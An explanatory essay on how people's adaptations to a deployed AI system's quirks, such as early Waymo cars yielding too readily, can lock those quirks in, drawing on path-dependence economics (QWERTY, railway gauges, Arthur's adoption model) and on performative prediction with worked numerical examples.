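# How environments reshaped around deployed AI lock in its behavioral quirks

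## What does it mean for the world to lock in an AI system's quirks?

People who live or work alongside an AI system adjust to what it does. Drivers learn how a self-driving car behaves at a junction, and programmers write code around the answers that a language model tends to give. Most of this adjustment is harmless, and some of it is the reason people buy the system. It becomes a problem when people have adjusted to a behavior that nobody wanted, because removing that behavior later disrupts everyone who relies on it. Economists have studied a similar pattern, called path dependence, since the 1980s. A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options. The standard examples are keyboard layouts and videotape formats. An AI system's behavior may persist in a similar way, often even though the system's makers could remove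 it with a software update.

### A robotaxi that yields too readily

Early cars from Waymo, the American robotaxi company, gave way too easily. When two human drivers reach a four-way stop at the same moment, the more assertive one usually goes first, but a Waymo would always let the other driver go. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview, the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley called these early cars deferential.

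The waiting is a quirk, which is a stable behavior of a deployed system that its makers neither specified nor wanted, or that they no longer want. Waymo may well have wanted caution at first, but a manager there told Bindley that cars which are too passive can disrupt traffic. An adaptation is a change that people, organizations, software or infrastructure make in response to how the system behaves. A driver who has learned to go first without looking twice has adapted, and so has a dispatcher who adds two minutes to every robotaxi trip. Correction means removing the quirk by patching, retraining, replacing or retiring the system. The switching cost is what those who adapted must then spend or lose, such as the dispatcher's work on a new schedule or the driver's near miss with a car that no longer waits. Lock-in occurs when a known quirk stays because accumulated adaptations have made the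 switching cost greater than correction seems worth.

Waymo's quirk was not locked in, because the company changed the software to make its cars what it called "confidently assertive". A Waymo that reaches the stop first is now more likely to go. The change drew new complaints about lane changes without a signal and an illegal U-turn, though Waymo denied that it intended to bend the rules. The quirk might have been harder to fix if Waymo had waited while other road users got used to it.

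### Four steps from quirk to lock-in

The quirk first has to become predictable. Other drivers can learn to expect a self-driving car to yield if it does so every time, but not if it yields at random. Since the whole fleet runs the same software, what they learn from one car holds for all the others, so the quirk can affect driving across a city in a way that one timid human driver can't.

Others then adapt to the robotaxi. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) divide those who adapt to an AI system into people, institutions and other algorithms, and all three could adapt here. Drivers might stop waiting their turn. The city's traffic office might see queues behind the robotaxis and lengthen a green light. A rival company might train its own cars on recordings of streets where robotaxis give way. The software version of this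 is Hyrum's Law, the observation that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behavior of an interface.

In the third step, the adaptations accumulate and come to depend on one another. Most of the doubtful cases will turn out to be doubtful at this step. If ten thousand drivers share a habit, each could probably unlearn it separately in a few weeks. But if the green light is timed for that habit, the bus timetable depends on the green light, and the rival's cars are designed around both, nobody can undo one part alone. Railways are the classic case. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, describes how new railways have nearly always taken the gauge (the distance between the rails) of the lines they connect to, even where their engineers preferred another. A line with neighbors has little reason to convert unless they convert too, so converting requires coordination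 as well as moving the rails. The article takes from the economist Paul David three conditions for path dependence: parts that must fit together, a technique that works better the more others use it, and investments that are hard to undo. A driver's habit at a four-way stop meets the last condition poorly, but a signal system or a trained fleet might meet it better.

The fourth step, correction, burdens everyone who adapted to the quirk, though the patch itself may be inexpensive for the maker. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported in November 2026 that Waymo had recalled its cars over their handling of closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. The recall was a software update, and the cars stayed where they were. The maker's expenses for such an update don't include the risk to a driver who enters an intersection as usual, expecting a robotaxi to wait, when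 it no longer does.

### Enveloping, and adjustment that nobody planned

Fitting the surroundings to the machine can also be a sensible plan. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "enveloping" more broadly to mean arranging an environment so that a machine of limited ability can work in it. His standard example is the dishwasher. As Floridi (2015) points out in *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence*, engineers get dishes clean by building a small environment around a simple machine, rather than by building a robot that washes dishes the way people do.

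Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, likewise attributed the early progress of driverless vehicles to surroundings that had become more suitable for them. He wrote this before robotaxis carried passengers through ordinary city streets, and better software has since reduced the vehicles' dependence on suitable surroundings.

*AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) turns the idea into a rule for designers, who must know a machine's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries before they can draw an envelope around it. Robbins works out that a complete envelope for a driverless car would require signs and road markings that emit signals, and roads free of pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Spelling out these requirements gives the public a chance to decide that the envelope is not worth it.

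When adjustment is unplanned, there is no point at which people decide whether to allow it. Each driver who pushes in front of a robotaxi does so to save a few seconds, and the habit spreads. Floridi also describes this kind of adjustment, using a parody of a marriage. One partner, A, does more and more of the housework but is inflexible, while the other, H, is adaptable and increasingly lazy. A ends up reshaping H's behavior "practically, if not purposefully". The same chapter notes that rooms have square corners largely because bricks and straight cuts are cheap, regardless of what the people inside might have chosen. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners could one day have round walls and long-legged furniture because these suit the machines.

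Planned and unplanned adjustments also tend to have different effects when the AI system later changes. If a car's sensors improve, a transmitter in a stop sign becomes unnecessary but does no harm, whereas the habit of pushing in front of the car becomes dangerous if it stops yielding. The distinction isn't always clear (the longer green light in the example is a deliberate response to unintended software behavior), but adaptations to a quirk are more likely to become hazards when someone removes the quirk.

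### When correction stops paying

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how waiting affects whether a fix is worthwhile. Suppose the quirk loses people 10 units a month, mostly in time. The fix takes the developer 50 units, whenever it is made. Re-adaptation takes another 20 units for each month since launch, because every month adds habits, schedules and software that somebody would have to redo. Over the next 24 months, the fix would save 240 units. A fix in month *m* takes 50 + 20*m* units in total, so it is worthwhile as long as that stays below 240.

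| Month of the fix | Developer's cost | Adapters' cost | Total cost | Benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 240 | +150 |
| 9.5 | 50 | 190 | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| 12 | 50 | 240 | 290 | 240 | −50 |

Only the adapters' costs increase between month 2 and month 12. The quirk gets no worse in that time, and the patch gets no more expensive.

The result depends on the assumption that re-adaptation costs keep growing. If they level off after six months, at 120, the total never rises above 170 and the fix is worthwhile at any date. Drivers' habits may well follow this pattern. The result also depends on the time horizon. Counting the benefits over ten years instead of two raises them to 1,200, which moves the break-even point from month 9.5 to month 57.5.

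The developer pays the 50. Drivers, the traffic office and the rival company bear the burden of re-adapting, and the monthly 10 falls partly on passengers and partly on people stuck behind the robotaxi. The developer may leave the adapters' share out of its calculations because it doesn't bear that share. It has no contract with the drivers who learned to go first, and nobody adds up what they stand to lose.

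In the example, this neglect can prevent lock-in. A developer that bears the whole monthly cost of 10 and ignores the adapters will fix the quirk in month 12, spending 50 to gain 240. The fix leaves everyone else with 240 in costs, so the total is 50 worse than if the quirk had stayed. The neglect does its damage earlier, by giving the developer less reason to hurry. Each month of delay costs 30 (10 for the quirk and 20 for the new adaptations), and the developer sees at most 10 of it. Lock-in follows if the adapters' costs reach the developer after the break-even point has passed, through complaints, lost customers or pressure from a regulator.

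A developer that bears only a fifth of the quirk's cost would lose 48 over 24 months, so it would not spend 50 on a fix even on launch day. The quirk would stay even if nothing had adapted to it.

### Telling lock-in from its look-alikes

A case counts as lock-in if it meets four criteria:

1. Someone in a position to correct the quirk knows about it.
2. A fix is technically available.
3. The fix would have cost less, all costs included, at an earlier date.
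4. Adaptation is the reason the quirk stays.

The third criterion comes partly from a dispute among economists. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish outcomes that are costly to change from errors that somebody could have remedied. On the numbers above, changing the robotaxi in month 12 would cost more than it would gain, so leaving it alone is the right choice. Leaving it alone in month 2 was a mistake only if somebody knew enough to act then. If nobody noticed the quirk until month 12, the outcome is regrettable but not inefficient in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms. They think remediable errors are much harder to document than the literature on path dependence suggests, which is a good reason to ask for dates and costs before calling anything lock-in.

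The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. If a quirk lasts for years after people have got used to it, that is weak evidence, because the quirk might have lasted anyway. It would be stronger evidence if the maker withdrew a fix because people who had adapted to the quirk protested, or kept the old behavior available for their sake.

Sometimes a quirk lasts because nobody has noticed it or taken it seriously. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before, mostly in metaphors. The company measured the rise but did not find it especially alarming. Its researchers did not find the cause until GPT-5.4, some months later, when they traced the habit to a training reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's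 responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had begun before the diagnosis, so OpenAI had to suppress it with a written instruction in its coding tool, Codex.

A quirk can survive several model generations without being locked in, though from outside it may look as if it is. OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone who had built anything around the goblins, and slow diagnosis and an unlucky training schedule are enough to explain why they survived. A quirk can also persist just because its makers or users enjoy it, and this may explain a little of the goblins' survival. OpenAI grants that some people find them delightful, and it published a command that removes the instructions suppressing them.

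A quirk can also persist because it is hard to fix. Waymo's cars would slow or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive on. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company identified a software issue, updated the cars on November 17, 2025, and believed that they now handled such buses better than human drivers do. The school district in Austin, Texas, told the federal road safety regulator about five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district wanted the behavior gone, and there is no sign that anyone else had come to rely on it. The case fails the second criterion, at least for those weeks, and probably the fourth.

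### Dependence on a vendor

In business writing, "lock-in" usually means instead that a customer cannot easily leave a supplier. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) give the standard account in *Coordination and Lock-In*. They say a product has switching costs if a buyer will purchase it repeatedly and find it costly to change sellers. The seller gains market power over that buyer, although they add that such lock-in "is seldom absolute".

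A city that hands its night buses to one robotaxi company may depend on that company for a decade, even if the company fixes every quirk within a week. A quirk could also outlast the vendor that introduced it. If drivers have learned that driverless cars give way, they will expect the same of the next company's cars. This second case is closer to what Farrell and Klemperer call "collective switching costs", which arise when users choose one after another and the early choices constrain the later ones. A vendor profits from customers who cannot leave, but a quirk it cannot remove may be a nuisance to it.

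The two overlap because replacing a system is one way to correct it, and a dependent customer can no longer do that. That leaves patching, which only the vendor can do. If the vendor offered a free patch, a customer who had been waiting on the vendor would gladly install it, while one who had adapted to the quirk would ask for the old behavior back because the schedules and software no longer work without it.

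## When does an early accident become hard to reverse?

Programmers often build around a quirk because others already have, which means the tools exist and colleagues know the workarounds. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed that when each choice makes the same choice more attractive to the next person, chance events can settle an economy on one technology. He also showed that this technology need not be the best available and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not shift it.

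### Arthur's model in numbers

Suppose software teams are starting to build on a language model with a quirk in how it formats its answers. Each team adopts one of two conventions. Teams using convention A build around the quirk, while teams using convention B follow the published specification and reject any answer that departs from it. For half the teams, A is worth 10 and B is worth 8. For the other half, the values are reversed. Each team that adopts a convention adds 0.5 to that convention's value for later teams, because it leaves behind tools, examples and people who know how to use them. This example uses Arthur's structure with invented numbers.

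Teams arrive one at a time, in random order. Each picks the convention that is worth more to it at the time and keeps it. At first every team follows its own leaning, so A's lead over B rises by one when an A-leaning team arrives and falls by one when a B-leaning team does. The lead therefore behaves like a random walk, such as a running tally of coin tosses.

The walk ends when the lead outweighs a team's leaning, which is worth 2. A lead of 4 adds 2, which only ties with the leaning, so a team presumably sticks with its leaning. A lead of 5 adds 2.5, and from then on both types of team choose the leader and every new arrival widens the gap.

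Since the two sides are symmetrical, each convention wins half the time. A random walk that stops at a lead of *k* in either direction takes *k*² steps on average. Here *k* is 5, so the average is 25 teams. One run in sixteen ends after five teams because all five favor the same convention, while about one in ten is still undecided after 50.

The table follows a run that A wins, from the point of view of a B-leaning team that is about to choose.

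| Teams already on A | Teams already on B | Value of A | Value of B | Subsidy that makes B equal to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 15 | 10 | 15.5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 28 | 15 | 13 |
| 115 | 10 | 65.5 | 15 | 50.5 |

A subsidy of 1 would win over the team in the second row but not the one in the third. This is why Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the model, concluded that small incentives lose their effect once the market has tipped.

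So far neither convention is better overall, since each suits half the teams. If B is instead worth 1 more to every team, perhaps because the quirk behind A causes occasional errors, A-leaning teams adopt B once it leads by 3, while B-leaning teams adopt A only once it leads by 7. B is then more likely to win, but A still wins three times in ten.

### Dropping the assumptions

The result depends on increasing returns, meaning that a convention gains value as more people adopt it. If earlier adopters didn't each add 0.5, teams would keep following their own leanings, and a lucky early streak for A would shrink to a negligible share of the total. If each earlier adopter instead subtracted 0.5, perhaps because teams competed for the same few specialists, a lead of 5 for A would push even A-leaning teams toward B, and the market would split about evenly.

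A weaker effect takes longer to lock in a convention. With a bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.5, a convention needs a lead of 21 teams to tip the market. Reaching that lead takes 441 teams on average, which leaves far more time to correct the quirk. If the total bonus stopped growing at 2, no lead could outweigh a team's leaning. Arthur accepted that two technologies can share a market once the gains from adoption run out.

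Arthur's adopters also lack foresight, which can produce a bad outcome even when chance plays no part. In another of his examples, which *Path Dependence* reproduces, technique A gives 10 to each of its first ten adopters, 11 to each of the next ten, and so on. Technique B starts at 4 and rises by 3 with every ten adopters. Adopters who look only at today's payoff always choose A, yet a hundred adopters would earn 1,750 in total from B and only 1,450 from A.

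Liebowitz and Margolis object that anyone who knew these figures could profit from them. An owner of B could pay each of the first ten adopters a little over 6 and each of the next ten a little over 3, or about 90 in total. B would then roughly match A without further subsidy, and the owner could recover the money from later adopters out of the 300 gained. The objection is partly persuasive for AI systems because, unlike many conventions, they usually have an owner. A developer that wants customers to keep to the specification can offer them free tools or support early on, while a small subsidy still works.

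Arthur found that rational expectations about other people's choices can also strengthen the tendency to lock in. If an option's value depends on later adopters as well as earlier ones, a team that leans toward B but expects A to win will choose A from the start. *History vs. Expectations* (Krugman, 1989) contrasts outcomes that depend on history with outcomes that depend on self-fulfilling prophecy. A rumor that the developer will never fix the quirk could then have the same effect as an early accident, and a credible date for the fix could undo that effect.

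Finally, the teams in the model never coordinate. In practice, they could agree on B through a standards body or follow a large firm that had chosen it. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists both routes, along with uncoordinated adoption and converters. A converter here would be a small program that lets teams on either convention use tools written for the other. Each new team would then add 0.5 to both conventions, so neither could gain an advantage just by having more teams.

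### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the best-known case. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its typebars, the metal arms that strike the paper, would jam less often. Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals soon sold typewriters with no typebars to jam. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, which had a main row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

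In David's account, touch typing locked in QWERTY. It appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Typists preferred to learn the keyboard they would find in most offices, and offices preferred machines that typists already knew. New designs had made it cheap to change a machine's layout, but the cost of retraining typists kept rising. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option because adapting the machines was cheaper than retraining the typists. An AI developer would be making the same calculation if it kept a quirk because its customers' code depended on it.

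David went further and argued that the industry had standardized too early on "the wrong system". August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

### The disputed typing evidence

Liebowitz and Margolis challenged that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and retold the story for general readers in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). After a long search, they found a copy of the Navy report held by a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont. The report described fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak keyboards and went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75 percent. Eighteen others took further training on QWERTY and gained 28 percent.

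The Navy's Dvorak and QWERTY groups were not comparable. The report did not explain how the Navy had picked the typists, and it measured the two groups' progress differently. For the Dvorak group, it compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, and averaging the first four was enough to cut the measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and, according to Earle Strong, a professor who later ran his own test, had conducted the Navy experiment himself.

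Strong's test for the federal government in the 1950s was better designed. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak. They then kept training on Dvorak while ten typists of similar skill trained on QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that the retraining would never pay for itself. In two smaller studies in the 1970s, typists were roughly back at their old speed after about 100 hours.

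With only ten typists in each group, Strong's result doesn't settle which keyboard layout is better. The typists also already knew QWERTY, so the comparison is useful to an employer deciding whether to retrain its staff, but it doesn't show which layout would be better for a beginner. Much of what Strong measured may have been the difficulty of switching.

Douglas Puffert, the economic historian who wrote *Path Dependence*, thinks each side is partly right. He agrees with Liebowitz and Margolis that a switch would cost more than it gained. But he says they attacked a popular story in which one typing contest made QWERTY the winner, and never addressed David's actual mechanism, the typing schools. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have offered their own training, but didn't show that any did so at the time. Puffert also reports an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman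 that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than Dvorak and other alternatives, which would be a much smaller loss than the Navy figures implied.

A later study, *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), found QWERTY's origins less accidental, concluding that the layout was about as good a solution to a serious but temporary problem as its designers could have managed in 1873. The layout stayed in use after the problem was gone. Arthur thought this was the most common pattern in practice: people adopt a technology for good reasons, and by the time conditions change, machinery and users have adjusted to it. An AI system's early caution could likewise start as a sensible choice and become a quirk only once the system improves.

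### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of the quarrel is about what would count as a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis separate path dependence into three degrees:

- *First-degree*: an early choice has lasting effects, but the result is no worse than the alternatives. It makes little difference which side of the road a country drives on.
- *Second-degree*: the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when it mattered.
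- *Third-degree*: people knew of a better option, or could have known, and reaching it would have gained more than it cost, yet they did not take it.

Only the third degree is a remediable error, and only it conflicts with the standard economic view that people take worthwhile opportunities. The Navy result would have made QWERTY a clear example, because employers would have been passing up an investment that repaid itself in ten days. If Strong was right, the keyboard belongs in the second degree at most. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that third-degree cases should be rare, since anyone who could see the gain would have reason to organize the change.

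Defenders of the theory reply that this is the wrong test. Puffert points out that the usual examples involve people who could not foresee how a technology would develop, so nobody was claiming that they had ignored a known remedy. David later argued that the idea of third-degree path dependence was incoherent. Puffert adds that the three degrees leave out how gains and losses are divided. This matters for AI quirks because the developer who decides on a fix is usually not one of the people who have adapted to the quirk, so keeping it could be efficient and still be unfair to those who put up with it.

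The best candidate for a third-degree case may be the small coal wagons on Britain's railways, which critics were already mocking in 1915. *Path Dependence* describes research estimating that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and earned a social return of about 24 percent. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and regulation required the railways to carry them or pay heavy compensation. The savings would also have been small until most of the old wagons were gone. Britain replaced them only after it nationalized the railways and the mines in the 1940s. Whether this was a remediable error depends on the cost of changing the ownership rules sooner, which the research did not estimate.

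### Why users wait for one another

Even people who would all gain from a change may fail to make it. Suppose two firms exchange files in a format that copies a model's quirk. Each earns 10 now and would earn 13 if both moved to a format without the quirk. A firm that moves alone earns 4, because it can no longer read the other's files. A firm can safely move first if it knows the other would follow.

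But a firm may not know how much the other would gain by switching. If it sees a 60 percent chance that the other will follow, going first is worth 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 4 = 9.4 on average, which is less than the 10 it already has. So it waits, and the other firm waits for the same reason. Neither will go first unless it thinks the chance is above two-thirds. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analyzed this problem in 1985 and called it excess inertia. They found that communication can eliminate it when all the users want the change, but may make it worse when they disagree.

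In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Farrell and Saloner studied users already committed to an old standard. When these users can move to a new standard only gradually, the first to move bear most of the temporary incompatibility, which again discourages everyone from switching. The opposite failure, which Farrell and Saloner call excess momentum, can occur when new users adopt a new standard too readily because they ignore the people left on the old one.

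When an AI system runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can change the model for every customer on the same day, so no customer has to switch first, as keyboard users would. This removes one source of inertia, but it makes excess momentum more likely if the developer gives little thought to customers who have adapted to the quirk. Customers may still have to coordinate when they have copied the quirk into files, rules or software that the developer doesn't control.

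### What persistence does not prove

By the early 1980s, QWERTY was the standard in nearly every place that used the Roman alphabet. Arthur counted only three exceptions among forty-five countries and gave the keyboard as an example of lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis, in Reason, took the same spread as a sign of quality, because they thought an American head start should have mattered little abroad. They also noted that computer users only had to retrain to switch layouts, and that few had done so. Either lock-in or quality could explain why a keyboard layout stays the same for a century.

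The worked example has the same ambiguity. If A were worth 10 and B 8 to every team, with no bonus for earlier adopters, every team would always choose A. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell this from a market that had tipped by accident. A quirk counts as locked in only if four conditions hold: building around it became more attractive as others did the same, this effect was strong enough to override what people would otherwise prefer, the adaptations are hard to redo, and nobody able to coordinate a change would find it worthwhile. If someone able to coordinate a change would find it worthwhile, the quirk more likely persists because of delay or neglect.

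Early leads sometimes collapse. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format arrived in summer 1977 with a longer playing time, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one, according to Liebowitz and Margolis. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stuck with an inferior product and found none. They placed the danger "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace." But a laboratory market has no decades-old equipment or trained workforce, so it is a weak test of lock-in that builds up through durable adaptations.

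Comparisons between places with different early histories are more revealing. Spain's railways have a different gauge from France's, and *Path Dependence* puts the estimated cost of converting them at 5 billion dollars, which has been enough to prevent the change. The choices of early railway builders can explain why the gauge changes at the border more easily than engineering merit can. Similar evidence for an AI quirk would come from two groups that use the same system for the same work, one of which started building around the quirk much earlier and now resists a fix that the other accepts.

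## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has influenced?

In Arthur's model, the two conventions stay the same while teams choose between them, whereas a developer can retrain an AI system on recent data, perhaps to remove a quirk. But those data come from people who have already reacted to the system. If drivers have learned to push in front of a hesitant robotaxi, the fleet's recordings will show many drivers pushing in, and a model trained on those recordings may learn to hesitate.

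Researchers call a prediction performative when deploying the model changes the data it is supposed to predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast invalidates itself because people act on it. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. A graph of the resulting outcome against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, shows why. A forecast comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal, because the forecast and the outcome are equal there, and an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal at least once. If the curve meets the diagonal more than once, the outcome can depend on which forecast came first.

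### A lender's forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem to machine learning. In one of its examples, a lender forecasts whether customers will default. A customer with a bad forecast pays a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The distribution map D takes a model's settings θ to D(θ), the data that appear once the model with those settings is in use. A model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ). In repeated retraining, the developer fits the best model to the current data, deploys it, collects the new data and fits again. A model is performatively stable if this procedure would leave it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk, but it need not be stable.

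The paper shows the difference with a biased coin, whose flip can stand for whether one of the lender's customers misses a payment. The model forecasts that the chance of a missed payment is 0.5 + θ in a riskier group and 0.5 − θ in a safer one, so θ measures how far apart the lender puts the two groups. The actual chances are 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ, where μ is the difference that exists without any model and ε is the strength of the feedback. In this example, both μ and ε are 0.2. The error is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a missed payment and 0 for a punctual one.

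A lender that starts at θ = 0 treats everyone alike and finds that 70 percent of the riskier group miss a payment. It retrains, forecasts 70 percent and raises that group's interest rate, so 74 percent now miss one. Each retraining sets θ to 0.2 plus a fifth of its previous value.

| θ | Forecast for the riskier group | Share that then misses a payment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
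| 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Retraining settles at μ/(1 − ε), or 0.25, short of the optimum of μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333. Even a lender that started at the optimum would retrain and move to 0.267, because its forecast of 83.3 percent would be higher than the actual missed-payment rate of 76.7 percent. On the data already collected, this move cuts the error from 0.1833 to 0.1789. But once the lender deploys the new model, customers respond to it and the error rises to 0.1860. At 0.25 the forecasts match the outcomes exactly, so the lender cannot tell from the latest data that a better model exists.

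However, "optimal" here only means most accurate. The model at 0.333 is more accurate partly because it drives the two groups further apart, which makes their behavior easier to predict. More people in the riskier group miss a payment under it than under the stable model, and that group would do better than under either model if the lender had never separated the groups. A developer that leaves a stable model for one with lower error therefore doesn't necessarily help its users.

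### Why the starting point can stop mattering

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on one stable model if a certain ratio, usually written ρ, is below 1. The ratio is sensitivity times smoothness, divided by strong convexity:

- *Sensitivity* is how far the data can shift when the model's settings move by one unit. The paper measures the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
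- *Smoothness* is how much the slope of the loss (the error that training minimizes) can change when the data shift by one unit. A smaller number means a smoother loss.
- *Strong convexity* is how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point.

If two models' settings are one unit apart, the data they produce differ by at most the sensitivity, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most the sensitivity times the smoothness. The more sharply the loss curves, the less this difference moves its lowest point. After retraining, the two models are therefore at most ρ apart. If ρ is below 1, every round brings them closer, wherever they started.

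Each round of retraining brings the lender's model five times closer to 0.25. If the first model is at 0.5 instead of 0, the next three are at 0.3, 0.26 and 0.252. The effect of an accidental early choice of model disappears within a few rounds, so under this condition the outcome can't be path dependent.

The basic framework also assumes an environment without memory, in which a model produces the same data regardless of what was deployed before it. Customers respond to a new model as if the old one had never existed, so they have nothing to unlearn and no switching costs. This assumption makes retraining easier to study, but it leaves out most of what could make a quirk hard to correct.

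Retraining doesn't always cause lock-in when ρ is 1 or more. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app could behave like this if it sent everyone to whichever road was empty yesterday. Its forecasts would keep being wrong, but no particular error would become permanent.

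### Two forecasts that both come true

Lock-in requires that more than one forecast could prove accurate once people react to the behavior it produces. As an invented example, suppose a robotaxi forecasts how likely another driver is to wait for it at a four-way stop. If the forecast is below 50 percent, the car hesitates, and drivers wait only 40 percent of the time. If the forecast is 50 percent or higher, the car pulls out confidently, and drivers wait 90 percent of the time. Forecasts of 40 percent and 90 percent would therefore both prove accurate.

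Forecasts of 0.4 and 0.9 are both stable, since each comes true once the cars act on it. The risk is 0.24 at 0.4 and only 0.09 at 0.9, because behavior that is nearly always the same is easier to forecast. But a company that starts below 0.5 will retrain to 0.4 and stay there. A forecast of 0.9 would have a risk of 0.49 on the recordings from its hesitant cars, about twice that of the model in use.

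Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. They also split a new model's effect on error into two parts. Learning is the change in error on the current data, and steering is the further change that comes from the model shifting the data. In the robotaxi example, switching from 0.4 to 0.9 raises the error by 0.25 through learning and lowers it by 0.40 through steering. Retraining takes only learning into account.

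A cautious experiment could also mislead the company. If it raises the forecast to 0.45, the cars still hesitate and the risk rises slightly, to 0.2425. At 0.5, drivers start to wait, but the forecast is so far below their actual behavior that the risk is 0.25, still higher than before the experiment. The company would have to try a larger increase, or retrain once more after crossing the threshold, to discover the gain.

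Retraining can get stuck here, but this isn't yet lock-in. An engineer who knew about the second stable point could set the value to 0.9, and drivers without memory would respond at once, so the repair would be no harder in the fifth year than in the first week.

### Adding memory

Drivers take time to change their habits. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) accounts for this kind of delay by making each round of data depend on the previous round as well as on the current model. In one version, some groups react to the current model while others still react to older ones. In another, the data move a fixed fraction of the way toward the current model's D(θ) each round, so the influence of older models fades.

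This kind of memory only delays change. Brown and colleagues assume that a change in the last round's data or in the model produces a smaller change in the next round's data. Under that assumption, if the developer keeps one model in place, the data settle into a pattern that depends only on that model. Brown and colleagues also prove that if the responses are weak enough, ordinary retraining reaches a stable combination of model and data, even if the developer retrains before people have finished adjusting to the current model.

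When outcomes also depend on past outcomes, they must respond more weakly to forecasts for retraining to settle. In one of the paper's examples, each outcome is 1 plus 0.6 times the previous outcome plus 0.6 times the current forecast. Retraining sets each forecast equal to the latest outcome, so each forecast is 1 plus 1.2 times the one before, and the forecasts grow without limit. Without the dependence on the previous outcome, they would settle at 2.5.

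Memory does more damage when the response has a threshold. In the robotaxi example, suppose that drivers wait for the car 70 percent of the time at launch. The first model forecasts only 40 percent, so the cars hesitate. Each month, the rate at which drivers wait moves a tenth of the remaining distance toward the rate that the cars' driving would eventually produce.

While the cars hesitate, the share of drivers who wait falls from 70 percent toward 40 percent, reaching 50.5 percent after ten months and 49.4 percent after eleven. Delaying the first retraining from month 10 to month 11 changes the outcome, even though the drivers and the software are the same. If the company first retrains in month 10, the new forecast is just above one half, so the cars pull out without hesitating, and the share climbs to 90 percent with further retraining. If it waits until month 11, the new forecast is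 just below one half, so the cars keep hesitating, and the share falls to 40 percent.

The company can still correct the quirk later by installing a forecast of 0.9 and keeping it in place. Once the share of drivers who wait has fallen to 40 percent, it recovers to 45 percent after one month, 49.5 percent after two and 53.6 percent after three. Retraining in either of the first two months would undo the correction, because the new forecast would again be below one half, but from the third month on, retraining helps. Meanwhile, the cars drive as if nine drivers in ten will wait when only about half do. The risk in the first month is 0.45, nearly twice that of the model the company replaced, and at an intersection some of those errors could cause collisions.

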